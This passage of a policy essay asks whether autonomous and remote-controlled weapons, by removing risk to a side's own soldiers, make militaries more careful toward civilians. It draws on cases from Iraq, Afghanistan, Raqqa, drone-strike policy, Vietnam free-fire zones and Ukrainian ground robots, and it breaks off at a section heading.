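In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew. British investigators found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and that transponder identification had failed. Ten days later Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

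Mistakes like these give an army a reason to be careful with every unidentified aircraft, as long as it has its own crews in the air. But some remedies, such as repairing transponders and loading the right codes, protect only friendly crews. Having a person examine each target before launch also protects airliners, but it takes time in which a real missile could hit the battery. The soldiers who fired at the Tornado believed such a missile was coming, so waiting to protect friends in the air seemed to increase the danger to friends on the ground (r in the model).

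In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen mistakenly fired two missiles at an American Reaper drone near the Red Sea, but both failed. A hit would have destroyed an expensive machine but killed no one. That December the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group, nearly killing the two aviators, who ejected. If militaries flew only drones, they would have less reason to fix the procedures behind such errors.

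On land, CNA reports, fratricide accounted for 17 per cent of American casualties in the main combat phase in Iraq in 2003. Misidentification also led to about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, in an area of daily attacks, American forces mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. Transponders on every American soldier would not have saved the girls, but a better way to tell sickles from weapons might have, and it could also prevent some attacks on friendly troops.

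### "Unintended engagement" in Pentagon policy

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The 2012 version defined these as force "resulting in damage to persons or objects" that operators did not intend to target. The current definition, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is force "against persons or objects" that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Both definitions treat an American soldier and a villager alike, as persons. Officials who review a new weapon must also check that its design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets", which again covers both.

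Human Rights Watch criticised the change from "resulting in damage to" to "against". It argued that, under the new wording, a weapon that mistakenly targeted a civilian would count as a failure, but one that damaged infrastructure civilians depend on might not. A Pentagon official replied that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The criticism seems partly right, because the 2023 definition still includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", which should cover some but not all of that indirect harm.

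The collateral-damage clause could also treat friends and civilians differently. Collateral damage usually means harm to civilians and their property, and the clause counts only an unacceptable amount of it. If a commander lawfully accepts that an attack will probably kill two villagers, their deaths need not be an unintended engagement. The directive has no similar clause for friendly deaths. It aims to reduce all unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" but does not specify whether the acceptable level is the same for friends and civilians, so it does not rule out something like the weight w.

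Some of the directive's safeguards do not depend on such a weight. An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get input from an operator. This limit works roughly like a timer on a mine and protects people whom the weapon cannot recognise. But the directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions or unexploded ordnance, so it excludes the weapons that best fit the incidental-protection argument.

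Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts some weapons that defend bases with personnel or vehicles with crews, if an operator supervises them, they target only equipment, and they are there to stop urgent or massed attacks. It also exempts supervised weapons that target equipment to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, without requiring that the attacks be urgent or massed. Read literally, the directive lets a weapon guarding an uncrewed boat skip senior review in more circumstances than one guarding a crewed boat.

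The drafters may not have intended this difference, and its practical effect could be small. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Still, the rule requires less checking when nobody is aboard.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). The update was still under way in late July, according to Just Security.

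Michael Horowitz, a former official who was responsible for updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he was not especially worried, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Armies do have reasons to want reliable weapons even when none of their own troops are nearby. But reliability protects civilians only from malfunctions, since a mine that works as designed still kills a farmer who steps on it.

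Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, is less confident. His letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth (Gallego 2026) opens with the risks that a hasty revision poses to American troops, allies and partners. His first question is how the Pentagon will prevent friendly fire, and his fourth is how it will protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He warns that an accident could lead a host country to restrict American use of its bases or airspace.

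That threat gives civilians in a host country some protection even where no American soldier is nearby, because their government can withhold bases from the United States if it hurts them. Villagers in enemy territory lack this protection because their government has no bases to withhold. If no American troops are near them either, only the more general questions in Gallego's letter apply to them, such as whether the Pentagon's autonomous-warfare group has any staff dedicated to civilian harm.

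## When protecting soldiers puts civilians at risk

During the American occupation of Iraq, soldiers at checkpoints often had only seconds to decide whether an approaching car held a family or a bomb. As the insurgency grew, shootings at checkpoints and around convoys became the main way American forces hurt civilians, according to CNA. In one case, soldiers fired on a car carrying the Italian journalist Giuliana Sgrena and her rescuers. Soldiers who waited to see whether a car would stop might die, so protecting themselves meant endangering drivers who misread a signal. A robot at the same barrier could let the car drive right up to it.

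Commanders who kept mines off their own routes protected farmers as well as their troops. But at a checkpoint, the same act that protects the soldiers kills the driver, so the competitor hypothesis should fit this case well.

### The argument for a patient robot

The best-known version of the argument comes from the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. Its steps are roughly these:

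1. Soldiers who are unsure about a target have a reason to shoot early, because waiting could kill them.
2. A robot need not value its own survival much, if at all, and a commander can sacrifice it.
3. A robot can therefore hold its fire for as long as it is unsure.
4. A robot that does so will kill fewer civilians by mistake than a soldier would.

In the earlier model, removing soldiers from one's own side amounts to setting r, the danger to them, to zero, which raises the threshold for shooting. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin adds that robots could "assume risk on behalf of the noncombatant". Armies teach soldiers to do this, but some soldiers find it hard in practice.

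Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors, to combine information faster, and to avoid forcing new evidence to fit what they already expect. Those advantages have little to do with who is at risk, since an army could fit the same sensors to a crewed tank. Another of his reasons, that robots feel no anger, is more closely connected to that risk. He cites a 2006 US Army Surgeon General's report on soldiers and marines in Iraq, about 10 per cent of whom said they had mistreated non-combatants or needlessly damaged their property. Those who had lost a member of their team reported more ethical violations. Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, reports from the same survey that unethical behaviour was between 1.5 and 2 times as likely among people whose unit had suffered a casualty or who had screened positive for mental health problems.

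Danger to soldiers may therefore lead them to harm civilians, first out of fear and later out of revenge. The survey relied on what soldiers admitted, and units that lose members have usually seen more fighting, which could explain part of the link. But its findings are consistent with the wargame in which only the teams that had lost a crew recommended strikes.

Taking operators off the battlefield may not remove their anger. In *Building a Better WarBot*, Sparrow (2008) quotes a drone operator thousands of miles from the fighting who described powerful anger at seeing or hearing American troops under fire. Sparrow leaves open whether remote operators feel more or less hatred than soldiers on the ground. Remote operators lack the contact with local people that might restrain them.

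### How much a robot should value itself

The second step of the argument leaves someone to decide how much the robot is worth relative to civilian lives. In his Opinio Juris essay on this question, Kenneth Anderson found that he first had to decide how much soldiers' lives are worth relative to civilians' lives.

His test case is the 1999 Kosovo war, in which NATO was so much stronger that losing a few more people would hardly have affected the result. On the view Walzer put to Anderson, soldiers' lives matter only as military advantage, so they should have counted for very little there. Robots would also count for very little, so an army that strictly followed this view would be just as careful with soldiers as with robots.

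Anderson adds that commanders in practice describe keeping their soldiers alive as a military advantage, and that public support for humanitarian missions can depend on there being few or no casualties. Arkin's argument depends on this practice, because robots can make an army more careful only to the extent that it was giving its soldiers' lives extra weight.

Armies may also give extra weight to protecting their robots. Sparrow points out that shooting at a drone puts nobody's life in danger, so the operator cannot justify shooting back as self-defence in the moral sense. He cites a proposal to classify drones as "national assets", which would create a legal right to defend them. A designer who adopted that classification would write the robot's value into its rules of engagement, and people nearby would bear the risk.

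Commanders can also put soldiers in danger to recover an expensive robot. Sparrow suspected that they had already done so for a Predator drone, which cost more than $4.5 million when he wrote. He cites a British major's testimony that troops had risked their lives trying to retrieve crashed drones of another type. A recovery team needs protection, so an operation that began with no soldiers at risk ends with some exposed. Cheaper robots would reduce the temptation to rescue them, but they may also fail more often, and people would then have to complete their missions.

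People sometimes value robots for non-financial reasons. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, cites reports that soldiers treated bomb-disposal robots as comrades and were sometimes prepared to risk their lives for them. In the 1990s an American colonel stopped a test of a mine-clearing robot that lost one of its many legs each time it stamped on a mine, because he felt the test was inhumane.

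Setting the robot's value at zero can also endanger civilians. The Arms Control Association warns that an AI system without an instinct for self-preservation might take needless risks, bluffing and escalating because it has nothing to lose. The warning concerns confrontations between states, but something similar could happen in a crowded market, where a robot that walks up to a nervous gunman may start a gunfight that a frightened soldier would have avoided.

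### Being able to wait and choosing to

A Pentagon official praised robots for not getting hungry, not being afraid and not forgetting their orders. Sharkey replies that the same is true of a landmine or a washing machine. He also describes the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles until it detects a radar, checks whether the signal is friendly and, if it is not, dives onto the radar and explodes. The Harpy makes no attempt to preserve itself, but it cannot distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft site from one on the roof of a school.

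These machines satisfy the second step of Arkin's argument but still do not hold their fire, because designers have to build that restraint in. Sharkey illustrates this with a care home whose owner saves money by turning down the heating, so that elderly residents develop hypothermia. The law then forces the owner to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. The credit for keeping the residents warm belongs to the people who chose the rule and the setting, not to the thermostat. Designers likewise choose whether a robot must be 95 per cent certain before it fires or only 60 per cent. They give up less by choosing 95 per cent when no soldier is present, but they don't have to choose it.

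A robot could use the extra time to contact a human whenever it is unsure. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, objects that this gives up two of the main military advantages of autonomous weapons, their ability to decide faster than people and to work where radio links fail. He also argues that recognising which cases are difficult takes as much judgement as deciding them. An army that bought autonomous weapons for their speed is unlikely to want them to wait for a human decision.

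Arkin's standard for success also limits how long a robot can wait. He wants robots to follow the law better than soldiers do without any loss of mission performance. But a robot that holds its fire in doubtful cases will let some enemies escape. If designers may not accept that loss, they can make the robot wait longer only where waiting doesn't hurt the mission, or where better sensors make up for the loss.

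Arkin does not claim that restraint would come automatically. He supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, and expects robots to do better than soldiers only in narrow situations and alongside human troops. Elsewhere he accepts that governments should ban such weapons if they cannot reduce collateral damage. His argument therefore shows that designers can write a more careful specification, as the third step states, but the prediction in the fourth step requires that they will.

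Sparrow argues that because remote operators are safe, they ought to err on the side of caution, and designers can build in checks that would be impractical for a soldier under fire. Designers could give operators more information about a target's identity and history, and equip ground robots to talk to bystanders or use weapons less likely to kill. He did not think they had done this by 2008. Several reports described control units modelled on game consoles, which helped because recruits already knew how to use them, and a trainer said that Predator crews needed reminding that they were killing people. This evidence is anecdotal and concerns an early generation of machines, but it involves real design choices made when the operators were out of danger.

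The standard designers aim for also matters. Many defenders of autonomous weapons would be satisfied if robots killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. Sparrow replies that someone who deliberately or negligently killed two civilians for every ten combatants could not excuse it by pointing out that others typically kill three. Soldiers also make some of their mistakes because they fear for their lives. That excuse doesn't apply to robots, but a standard based on soldiers' record may still allow for it.

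Sparrow expects machines to recognise targets most reliably in anti-submarine warfare, in air combat and against tanks, where military equipment looks distinctive and civilians are comparatively few. He is much more doubtful that they can reliably recognise infantry or insurgents in cities. In those settings, holding fire would save the most civilians, and a robot might never become sure enough to shoot.

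Wood takes the argument further than Arkin does. If robots can wait, move closer and aim better than any human, they have little need to kill, and killing someone unnecessarily is wrong even in war. Wood concludes that the best arguments for autonomous weapons are arguments for non-lethal ones. If that is right, a designer with no soldiers to protect should reconsider both the robot's weapon and its threshold for firing.

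### Air strikes to rescue troops in Afghanistan

The war in Afghanistan provides some evidence about what happens when soldiers are in immediate danger. *Airstrikes*, a chapter of a 2008 Human Rights Watch report, separates strikes that American and NATO forces had planned from those they launched quickly, usually because insurgents were attacking troops on the ground. The report gives the yearly totals, using the lowest figures available (Human Rights Watch, 2008).

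| Period | Civilians killed by US and NATO air strikes | Civilians killed in attacks that may have been planned air strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 116 | 4 |
| 2007 | 321 | 7 |
| January to July 2008 | 119 | 0 |

Both entries for planned strikes are doubtful. It is unclear whether the 2006 attack was planned, and the 2007 attack, on a religious school in Paktika, may have been a rocket attack. Even if both count as planned strikes, they account for only 11 of about 556 deaths, or 2 per cent.

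Before a planned strike, forces watched the area for hours or days to learn who lived there, formally estimated the risk to civilians, and identified the target by sight. When troops were under attack, one of the only checks was an assessment by the soldier directing the aircraft, who was often under fire. Troops were usually instructed to withdraw without calling for a strike if civilians might be hurt. They called for strikes most often when they could not get away.

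The two kinds of strike differ in more than the danger to soldiers, so this evidence supports the competitor hypothesis less strongly than it seems to. The fights that led to rapid strikes often began because troops had poor information about where the insurgents were, and the air strikes then relied on the same poor information. Insurgents chose where to fight, sometimes in a village and sometimes to use the residents as shields. There was also little time to plan the strike. The figures count total deaths rather than deaths per strike, so part of the gap could exist because rapid strikes were more common.

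Replacing the soldiers with robots would remove some of these differences. Much of the hurry came from knowing that people would die if help was late, and a commander can let ambushed robots be destroyed. But the pilot would still not know who was inside a compound. A senior American military lawyer told Human Rights Watch that "problems happen when we don't know". Some of the strikes that killed civilians were aimed at retreating insurgents, and the hurry there came from the chance that the target would escape, which would be just as great for an army of robots.

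American and NATO forces in Afghanistan followed the same rules of engagement on offensive operations, but different ones when defending themselves. Both required "hostile intent" before an air strike. NATO defined this as "manifest and overwhelming force". The Americans defined it as the threat of imminent force, and an American general explained that imminent did not have to mean instantaneous. Human Rights Watch considered the American threshold much lower and thought it likely to cause mistaken attacks, since many Afghan civilians carried guns and insurgents wore no uniform.

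The American rules accepted weaker evidence when the purpose was to protect American troops, much as the model predicts. But NATO's other members also had soldiers to protect, and their written rule was stricter. An American commander dismissed that rule as ineffective because every country applied its own standard. Even if that was true, the same danger did not lead every army to write the same rule.

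Deploying only a few soldiers could be especially dangerous for civilians. American special forces worked in small, lightly armed groups, so they often needed aircraft to rescue them when they met a larger force. If an army replaces most of its infantry with robots, the few soldiers left among them might be in the same position, with little way to protect themselves except by calling in airstrikes.

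### More care without withdrawing anyone

Commanders also found ways to reduce the conflict between protecting soldiers and protecting civilians while keeping their soldiers in the field. In July 2007 NATO announced that it would use smaller munitions, delay attacks that might hurt civilians, and leave house searches to the Afghan army. Human Rights Watch reported that civilian deaths from air strikes fell significantly in the second half of that year, even though aircraft dropped a greater weight of bombs. But an air strike hit a wedding party in July 2008, and another killed civilians in Azizabad that August.

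From 2009, NATO's force made broader changes, including putting troops and snipers in better positions before an operation so that they would need less artillery or bombing if a fight broke out. Civilian casualties fell as a result, with no apparent increase in casualties among friendly forces, according to CNA. This suggests that at least some of the gains in civilian safety did not come at the soldiers' expense. Much of the conflict between protecting soldiers and protecting civilians seems to have arisen because planners left the hard decisions until troops were already under fire.

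This weakens the case for expecting a large benefit from robots, since some of that benefit was available without them. It also suggests looking for the benefit in decisions made before an operation begins. The changes in Afghanistan had their effect at that stage, and a robot's designers make nearly all their decisions then.

### Watching from a safe distance

On 21 February 2010, an American special forces team was waiting for daylight in Uruzgan province with Afghan soldiers and police when it received intelligence that insurgents were about to attack. The crew of a Predator drone spotted two vehicles driving towards the team and assumed they were hostile. CNA describes what followed.

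The drone's crew watched the two vehicles, later joined by a third, for about three and a half hours. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and drove away until they were some 12 kilometres from the team. Analysts elsewhere who were studying the same video described the passengers as less threatening than the crew did, and reported children among them. The crew did not pass this on to the team on the ground, which was responsible for the decision to attack. Helicopters then fired missiles and rockets at the vehicles until the pilots saw people running away in brightly coloured clothing of the kind Afghan women wear. There were 23 civilian casualties.

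The drone's crew met every condition in Arkin's argument. They were in no danger, had hours to look, and could have kept looking. But they were protecting soldiers who expected an attack, and they interpreted what they saw accordingly. Although the drone had nobody aboard, the operation still had soldiers on the ground. If they had not been in Uruzgan that morning, nobody could have justified the strike as a way of protecting them.

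The case was part of a wider pattern. Larry Lewis, who wrote the CNA report, had earlier studied air strikes in Afghanistan for the US military, using data from roughly mid-2010 to mid-2011. He found that drones caused civilian-casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft. The finding surprised many people because drones carry good cameras and small weapons and can stay over a target for hours.

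Lewis attributes the difference to the way the military used drones. The chain of command was complicated, and information did not always pass from one group to the next, as in Uruzgan. The drones' reputation for precision also led the forces using them to adopt inadequate procedures for choosing targets. The parcel company would make the same mistake if its engineers lowered the threshold because they trusted the new camera.

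The ratio compares incidents, so an attack that killed one person counts the same as one that killed twenty. It applies to one war and one period, as Lewis stresses, and does not show that a drone will always be ten times as dangerous as a jet. Without the counts behind the ratio, a reader cannot tell how uncertain it is or how much the missions of the two kinds of aircraft differed.

The comparison of crewed and uncrewed aircraft in Afghanistan is also a poor test of what happens when an army has nobody at risk. Afghan insurgents had few weapons that could reach a jet at altitude, so removing the pilot only slightly reduced the danger to the operator's own side. The main danger was to troops on the ground, and both kinds of aircraft flew to support them. The finding is still evidence against the idea that people will make careful decisions if they have a machine that can watch a target for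 a long time.

### Raqqa and the cost of staying away

Countries can keep their soldiers out of danger without using robots. In 2017 the United States and its allies helped Syrian partner forces capture Raqqa from Islamic State. The partners did most of the ground fighting, while the coalition provided air and artillery support. The battle killed many hundreds of civilians and left much of the city uninhabitable.

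RAND, an American research organisation, examined the battle in *Understanding Civilian Harm in Raqqa and Its Implications for Future Conflicts* (2022). The report connects the small number of American troops on the ground with heavier reliance on air strikes and artillery, and with weaker knowledge of where civilians were. Both effects count against the expectation that a robot would be more patient about firing because no soldier is at risk. The coalition had reduced the danger to its own soldiers, but it used that freedom to fire from a distance.

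Raqqa does not refute the competitor hypothesis, because the partner forces were still fighting street by street and needed help quickly. The danger had shifted to allied soldiers, and how much it counted would depend on how highly the commander valued them.

The loss of knowledge is harder to dismiss. In one of the Afghan cases in the CNA report, American snipers shot a man who climbed out of a ditch after a firefight, holding what looked like a weapon. The Afghan police beside them realised too late to save him that he was a local farmer, but the Americans learned at once that they had made a mistake.

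Raqqa also shows why comparing one robot with one soldier cannot settle whether robots make civilians safer, because civilians are exposed to the whole battle. Even if every robot behaved better than the soldier it replaced, people would still be fighting around it, and commanders might plan the rest of the battle differently because they had robots.

### What becomes feasible when nobody is at risk

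The law contains a version of the competitor hypothesis. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian deaths. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

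Governments commonly define a feasible precaution as one that is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Under the American manual, those considerations include danger to one's own forces. Walzer has long argued that soldiers must accept some additional risk to spare civilians, though not unlimited risk. The two positions differ on how much danger excuses a commander from taking a precaution, but under both, less danger is less of an excuse.

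Suppose soldiers outside a compound could watch it for another twenty minutes before attacking. Watching would cut the chance of killing a family of four from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, saving 0.32 civilian lives on average, but it carries a 10 per cent chance that one soldier dies. If the commander values a civilian at a fifth of a soldier, as in the earlier examples, the civilian lives saved count as 0.064 of a soldier's life. The expected loss is 0.1, so the commander attacks at once. If robots surround the compound instead, the main risk is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy gets away. When killing an enemy counts for a tenth of a soldier's life, that risk counts as only 0.01, so watching is clearly better. The law sets no such weights, but a commander who called the delay infeasible with soldiers would find it hard to say the same with robots.

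The duty to take precautions to protect civilians has limits even when no soldier is at risk. Military considerations remain, since waiting may let the target escape, use up a battery, or give the enemy time to jam the radio link. A commander also has to know about a danger to civilians before taking precautions against it, and may know less without troops there.

CNA suggests that using autonomous weapons may count as a feasible precaution under Article 57 if they turn out to hit the wrong people less often than other weapons do. The drone figures show why the comparison would have to cover the whole operation, because a lawyer in 2010 who looked only at the machine's specifications might have advised a commander to send the drone.

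Precautions to protect civilians can also include sending more soldiers. When battles in Afghanistan lasted for hours or days, Human Rights Watch questioned whether the United States was taking all feasible precautions, including using adequate forces. A larger ground force might have needed fewer bombs. A government that wants to avoid military casualties could use robots in place of the additional soldiers, but only if the robots can do the same work, such as searching a house.

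### The "near certainty" rule

In May 2013 President Obama adopted a policy for counterterrorism strikes outside the United States and areas of active hostilities. It generally required near certainty that the target was present and that the attack would not kill or injure non-combatants. The policy covered strikes in countries such as Yemen and Somalia, mostly by drone and usually with no American unit under fire nearby.

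The same country used the same kind of aircraft in Afghanistan, but its troops there could call for a strike on the threat of imminent force. The competitor hypothesis predicts this difference, though other explanations are possible. The government had legal and diplomatic reasons to be more careful in countries where it was not openly at war. Intelligence agencies had followed many of the targets for a long time, which made a demanding standard easier to meet. The rule also applied to crewed aircraft, because it covered places rather than machines.

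The American government could set aside the policy's stricter conditions when its own people were at risk. In March 2016, American aircraft attacked a camp in Somalia and killed about 150 people, whom the Pentagon described as al-Shabaab fighters preparing to attack American and African Union forces. The Pentagon justified the attack as self-defence, and strikes of that kind did not have to meet the usual conditions.

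It could also do so when few American troops were in danger. Later in 2016 the administration treated the Libyan city of Sirte as an area of active hostilities, which exempted the air campaign there while Libyan partner forces fought Islamic State on the ground. As in Raqqa, most of the soldiers at risk belonged to partner forces.

The rule's effect on civilian deaths is hard to isolate. For strikes outside areas of active hostilities, the US director of national intelligence counted between 64 and 116 non-combatant deaths in 473 strikes from January 2009 to the end of 2015, or at least one for every seven or so strikes, and one death in 53 strikes in 2016. But the rule already applied for more than two years of the first period, and independent groups counted considerably more deaths than the government did. In Pakistan, both strikes and reported civilian deaths had been falling since about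 2010, so lower numbers after 2013 cannot simply be attributed to the policy.

The estimate can also be wrong even when the rules require near certainty. In January 2015 an American drone strike on an al-Qaeda compound near Pakistan's border with Afghanistan killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. The US government had kept the compound under surveillance and believed no civilians were inside.

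## Robot assaults and areas with no friendly troops

The officials who approved that strike had to judge whether civilians were inside the compound. A commander who opens an area to artillery usually first judges whether any friendly troops are there, which is easier. Armies had rules for such areas long before they had armed robots, and those rules show which checks planners drop when they have nobody of their own to protect.

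Any weapon may fire into a free-fire area without further coordination with the headquarters that established it. A kill box is a block of ground and the airspace above it. Aircraft, and in some kill boxes artillery, may attack targets inside it without checking each attack with the headquarters that set it up. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019), which sets out doctrine for all the American services, lists both as "permissive" measures, meaning that they make attacks easier.

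An artillery unit that spots an enemy truck in a neighbouring unit's sector normally has to ask the neighbour before firing, in case a patrol is nearby. Inside a free-fire area it can fire without asking, but it still has to establish that the truck is a military target and consider who else is on the road. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make this explicit for two other permissive measures, lines beyond which certain weapons may fire without coordination. Fire beyond these lines must still follow the law of war, and drawing one is "not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area".

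In the earlier model, declaring a free-fire area means announcing that f is zero, because none of the harmless people the gunners might hit are friends. The declaration doesn't change w, the weight of a civilian's life, but the fall in f can lower the threshold by itself, as it did at the crossroads, even if every gunner understands the declaration correctly.

American doctrine also requires less expert supervision of air attacks when friendly troops are far away. If aircraft attack close to friendly troops, a specially qualified controller must fit each attack around the troops' movements. If the commander judges that the troops are far enough away, someone without that qualification may guide the aircraft, although another authority must still approve the release of weapons. This may make civilians less safe, because a controller who studies a target closely to avoid hitting soldiers might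 also notice a family beside it. The effect could be small, since most civilians killed by air strikes in Afghanistan died in strikes supporting troops under fire.

A no-strike list protects particular places regardless of where friendly soldiers are. The Joint Chiefs tell planners to turn the list into protective measures on the map, and warn that civilians may die if they don't. But the list covers only places that somebody has identified in advance, so it is unlikely to include a barn that a family moved into last week.

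### Weapons free and weapons tight

Air-defence crews under a "weapons free" order may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly, while those under "weapons tight" may fire only at what they have identified as hostile. The law of war and the rules of engagement apply under both orders, so crews keep all their duties to civilians.

A commander might order weapons free because no friendly aircraft are flying. The order puts no friendly aircrew at risk, but the safety of a civil aircraft with a broken transponder depends on what else the firing crew must check, such as whether the aircraft is following a published route.

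### Free-fire zones in Vietnam

American forces in Vietnam used free-fire zones, where South Vietnamese officials approved fire in advance so that units no longer had to ask before each attack. Those officials were supposed to know where villagers lived, so the arrangement weakened a check on harming civilians as well as on hitting friendly troops. Planners assumed that the villagers had gone, often because soldiers had moved them or aircraft had dropped leaflets telling them to leave. Many stayed, and others came back to farm.

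American rules still forbade attacks on civilians, but many soldiers and pilots concluded that anybody left in a zone was an enemy. In the model, this sets q, the chance that a figure is hostile before anyone takes a closer look, to one, so every figure passes whatever threshold is chosen. Units also had a reason not to correct the mistake, because their commanders measured progress partly by counting enemy dead, and dead civilians could be included in that count.

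People made this mistake by misreading a line on a map, and a planner could make it again when entering a boundary into a robot's software.

### What Ukraine's ground robots do

Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, or about 800 a day, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. The total combines supply, evacuation and combat missions, so it doesn't show how often robots fight. In September and October, the Third Army Corps retook more than 176 square kilometres near Lyman in Operation Vivaldi. 24 Канал reports that robots did up to 80 per cent of the supply work and 90 per cent of the evacuation of wounded, and replaced about 6,000 infantry. The percentages come from Mykola Zinkevych, commander of the corps' armed-robot unit, NC13.

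People steer the armed robots. Reuters journalists, whose dispatch The Jerusalem Post carried, watched NC13's operators in a command centre in the Kharkiv region use handheld controllers and black-and-white video to fire a robot's machine gun into a line of trees. The unit also has four-wheeled robots called Hyenas, which carry explosives (20 kilograms, in a mechanic's example) to a dugout or into the path of an enemy advance. On another mission, the unit sent a trailer with three bombs onto a bridge that Russian forces used for supplies, and blew it up. In May 2026, a different brigade used one robot as a distraction while another delivered 300 kilograms of explosives to a Russian shelter.

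The November assault near Lyman was much larger. Russian channels cited by Defense Express reported two robots with Mk 19 automatic grenade launchers, 18 with two AT4 anti-tank launchers each, and eight that were to blow themselves up at the Russian positions. Russian sources said their forces stopped the attack with explosive drones and bombs dropped from the air, and Axe also judged that the Russian drones had won.

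These accounts describe the weapons but not the orders, though the weapons suggest what the planners intended. An AT4 is used against light fortifications and armoured vehicles. A Mk 19 can fire up to 390 grenades a minute at targets as far as 2,200 metres away, and in this assault it was used for suppression, which means keeping defenders under cover more than hitting particular people. If infantry had been attacking, the operators would have had to stop or shift that fire before their own soldiers reached the trench. With robots attacking, they can keep firing for longer, and anyone else sheltering nearby no longer gets that break in the fire.

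### Steering a robot and letting it choose

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, published *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* in October 2025 and a slightly updated version in March 2026. Like the Pentagon, the ICRC calls a weapon autonomous only if it chooses its own targets. Such a weapon compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of tank. A mine is a rudimentary example. A weapon that only navigates by itself, or locks on to a target that a person has already picked, does not qualify.

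The remotely controlled robots at Lyman were not autonomous by that test, but the same corps has a tactic that comes closer. During Operation Vivaldi, it dropped explosive ground robots from heavy drones to attack Russian troops. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's 3rd Corps makes history by dropping combat robots behind Russian lines* describes this as the first use of the method. According to 24 Канал, the drones release the robots more than 10 kilometres behind the front, and the robots then travel to their assigned targets autonomously.

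If a person assigned those targets, the ICRC's definition excludes these robots too, but the danger to someone at the destination may be much the same. A dugout that held soldiers when the planner chose it may hold somebody else an hour later. An operator with a working video link could notice and stop the robot, but a robot that is only following a route will continue.

Jamming pushes designers towards less human control. Hills and vegetation already weaken the radio signal to a ground robot, and 24 Канал names fibre-optic cable and elements of artificial intelligence as possible remedies. The operator can keep watching the target through a cable, but not when software finishes the attack after the link fails. Both options keep soldiers out of danger, so an army's wish to protect them does not determine which one it buys.

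### Evidence of cruder objectives

The shield hypothesis predicts that planners of an all-robot attack will distinguish fewer kinds of people among those who remain. Some of what these units do fits that prediction. An operator who fires into a tree line or sends explosives at a dugout aims at a place and may never see who is in it. Reuters notes that ground robots cannot clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can. Soldiers who search a house room by room may find a family in the cellar before they shoot, while the operator of an explosive robot can do little more than decide whether to blow up the entrance.

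This seems to depend more on what the machines can do than on who is at risk. A robot with a loudspeaker and an arm that could open doors would give its operator more choices without endangering any soldier. Infantry also machine-gun tree lines and throw grenades into dugouts before looking inside, because looking is dangerous. These accounts include no comparable attack with infantry nearby, so they are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

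The targets in these accounts were also military. Ukrainian units have little reason to publicise a civilian death, but Russian channels would have had good reason to publicise one at Lyman, and Defense Express relays no such claim.

Civilians stay in places like this. In October 2025, more than a thousand were still in Pokrovsk, a city in the Donetsk region, when Russian soldiers were already entering it. Some people near the front are too old or ill to travel, and others refuse to leave their homes. Drones make the streets dangerous, so those who stay spend much of their time in cellars. From outside, a cellar with a family in it can look the same as one with soldiers.

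Drones have killed many civilians near the front, but the best-known UN findings concern attacks by human operators rather than machines pursuing crude objectives. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry reported on Russian attacks with short-range drones in and around Kherson, which had killed almost 150 civilians since July 2024. The operators watched their victims on live video, and their targets included pedestrians, people in cars, and ambulances. The commission concluded that the attacks were deliberate and amounted to murder as a crime against humanity.

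The operators could tell civilians from soldiers and attacked the civilians anyway, so careless specification does not explain those deaths. Finer categories or a better camera would only have helped the operators. In the model, the attacker wants to avoid F, but these attackers aimed to kill civilians. The Kherson attacks count against the idea that people become careful once they are safe and can see clearly.

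### Surrendering to a robot

Other operators have used the same safety to take prisoners. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had captured Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots. By the brigade's account, one explosive robot blew up at the soldiers' dugout, and when a second approached, the soldiers held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender. The operators held the second robot back, and flying drones led the men to Ukrainian lines. If the account is right, the surrender near Lyman in January 2026 was not the first to a ground robot. NC13's deputy commander told Reuters that at least two prisoners had surrendered to that unit's robots.

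Infantry take a risk when they accept a surrender, because a man with his hands up may be hiding a grenade, or somebody behind him may still be aiming a rifle. An operator some kilometres away doesn't face that risk and can wait and see, as the competitor hypothesis predicts. These operators also continued to treat enemies who had given up as a separate category, though they did not need to do so to protect anyone on their own side. Ukraine had prepared for such cases by publishing instructions in late 2022 on how Russian soldiers could surrender to a drone.

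Robots make other parts of taking prisoners harder. They cannot search a prisoner or dress a wound, and a soldier who surrenders by following a drone across open ground may come under fire from his own side.

### What a prisoner is worth

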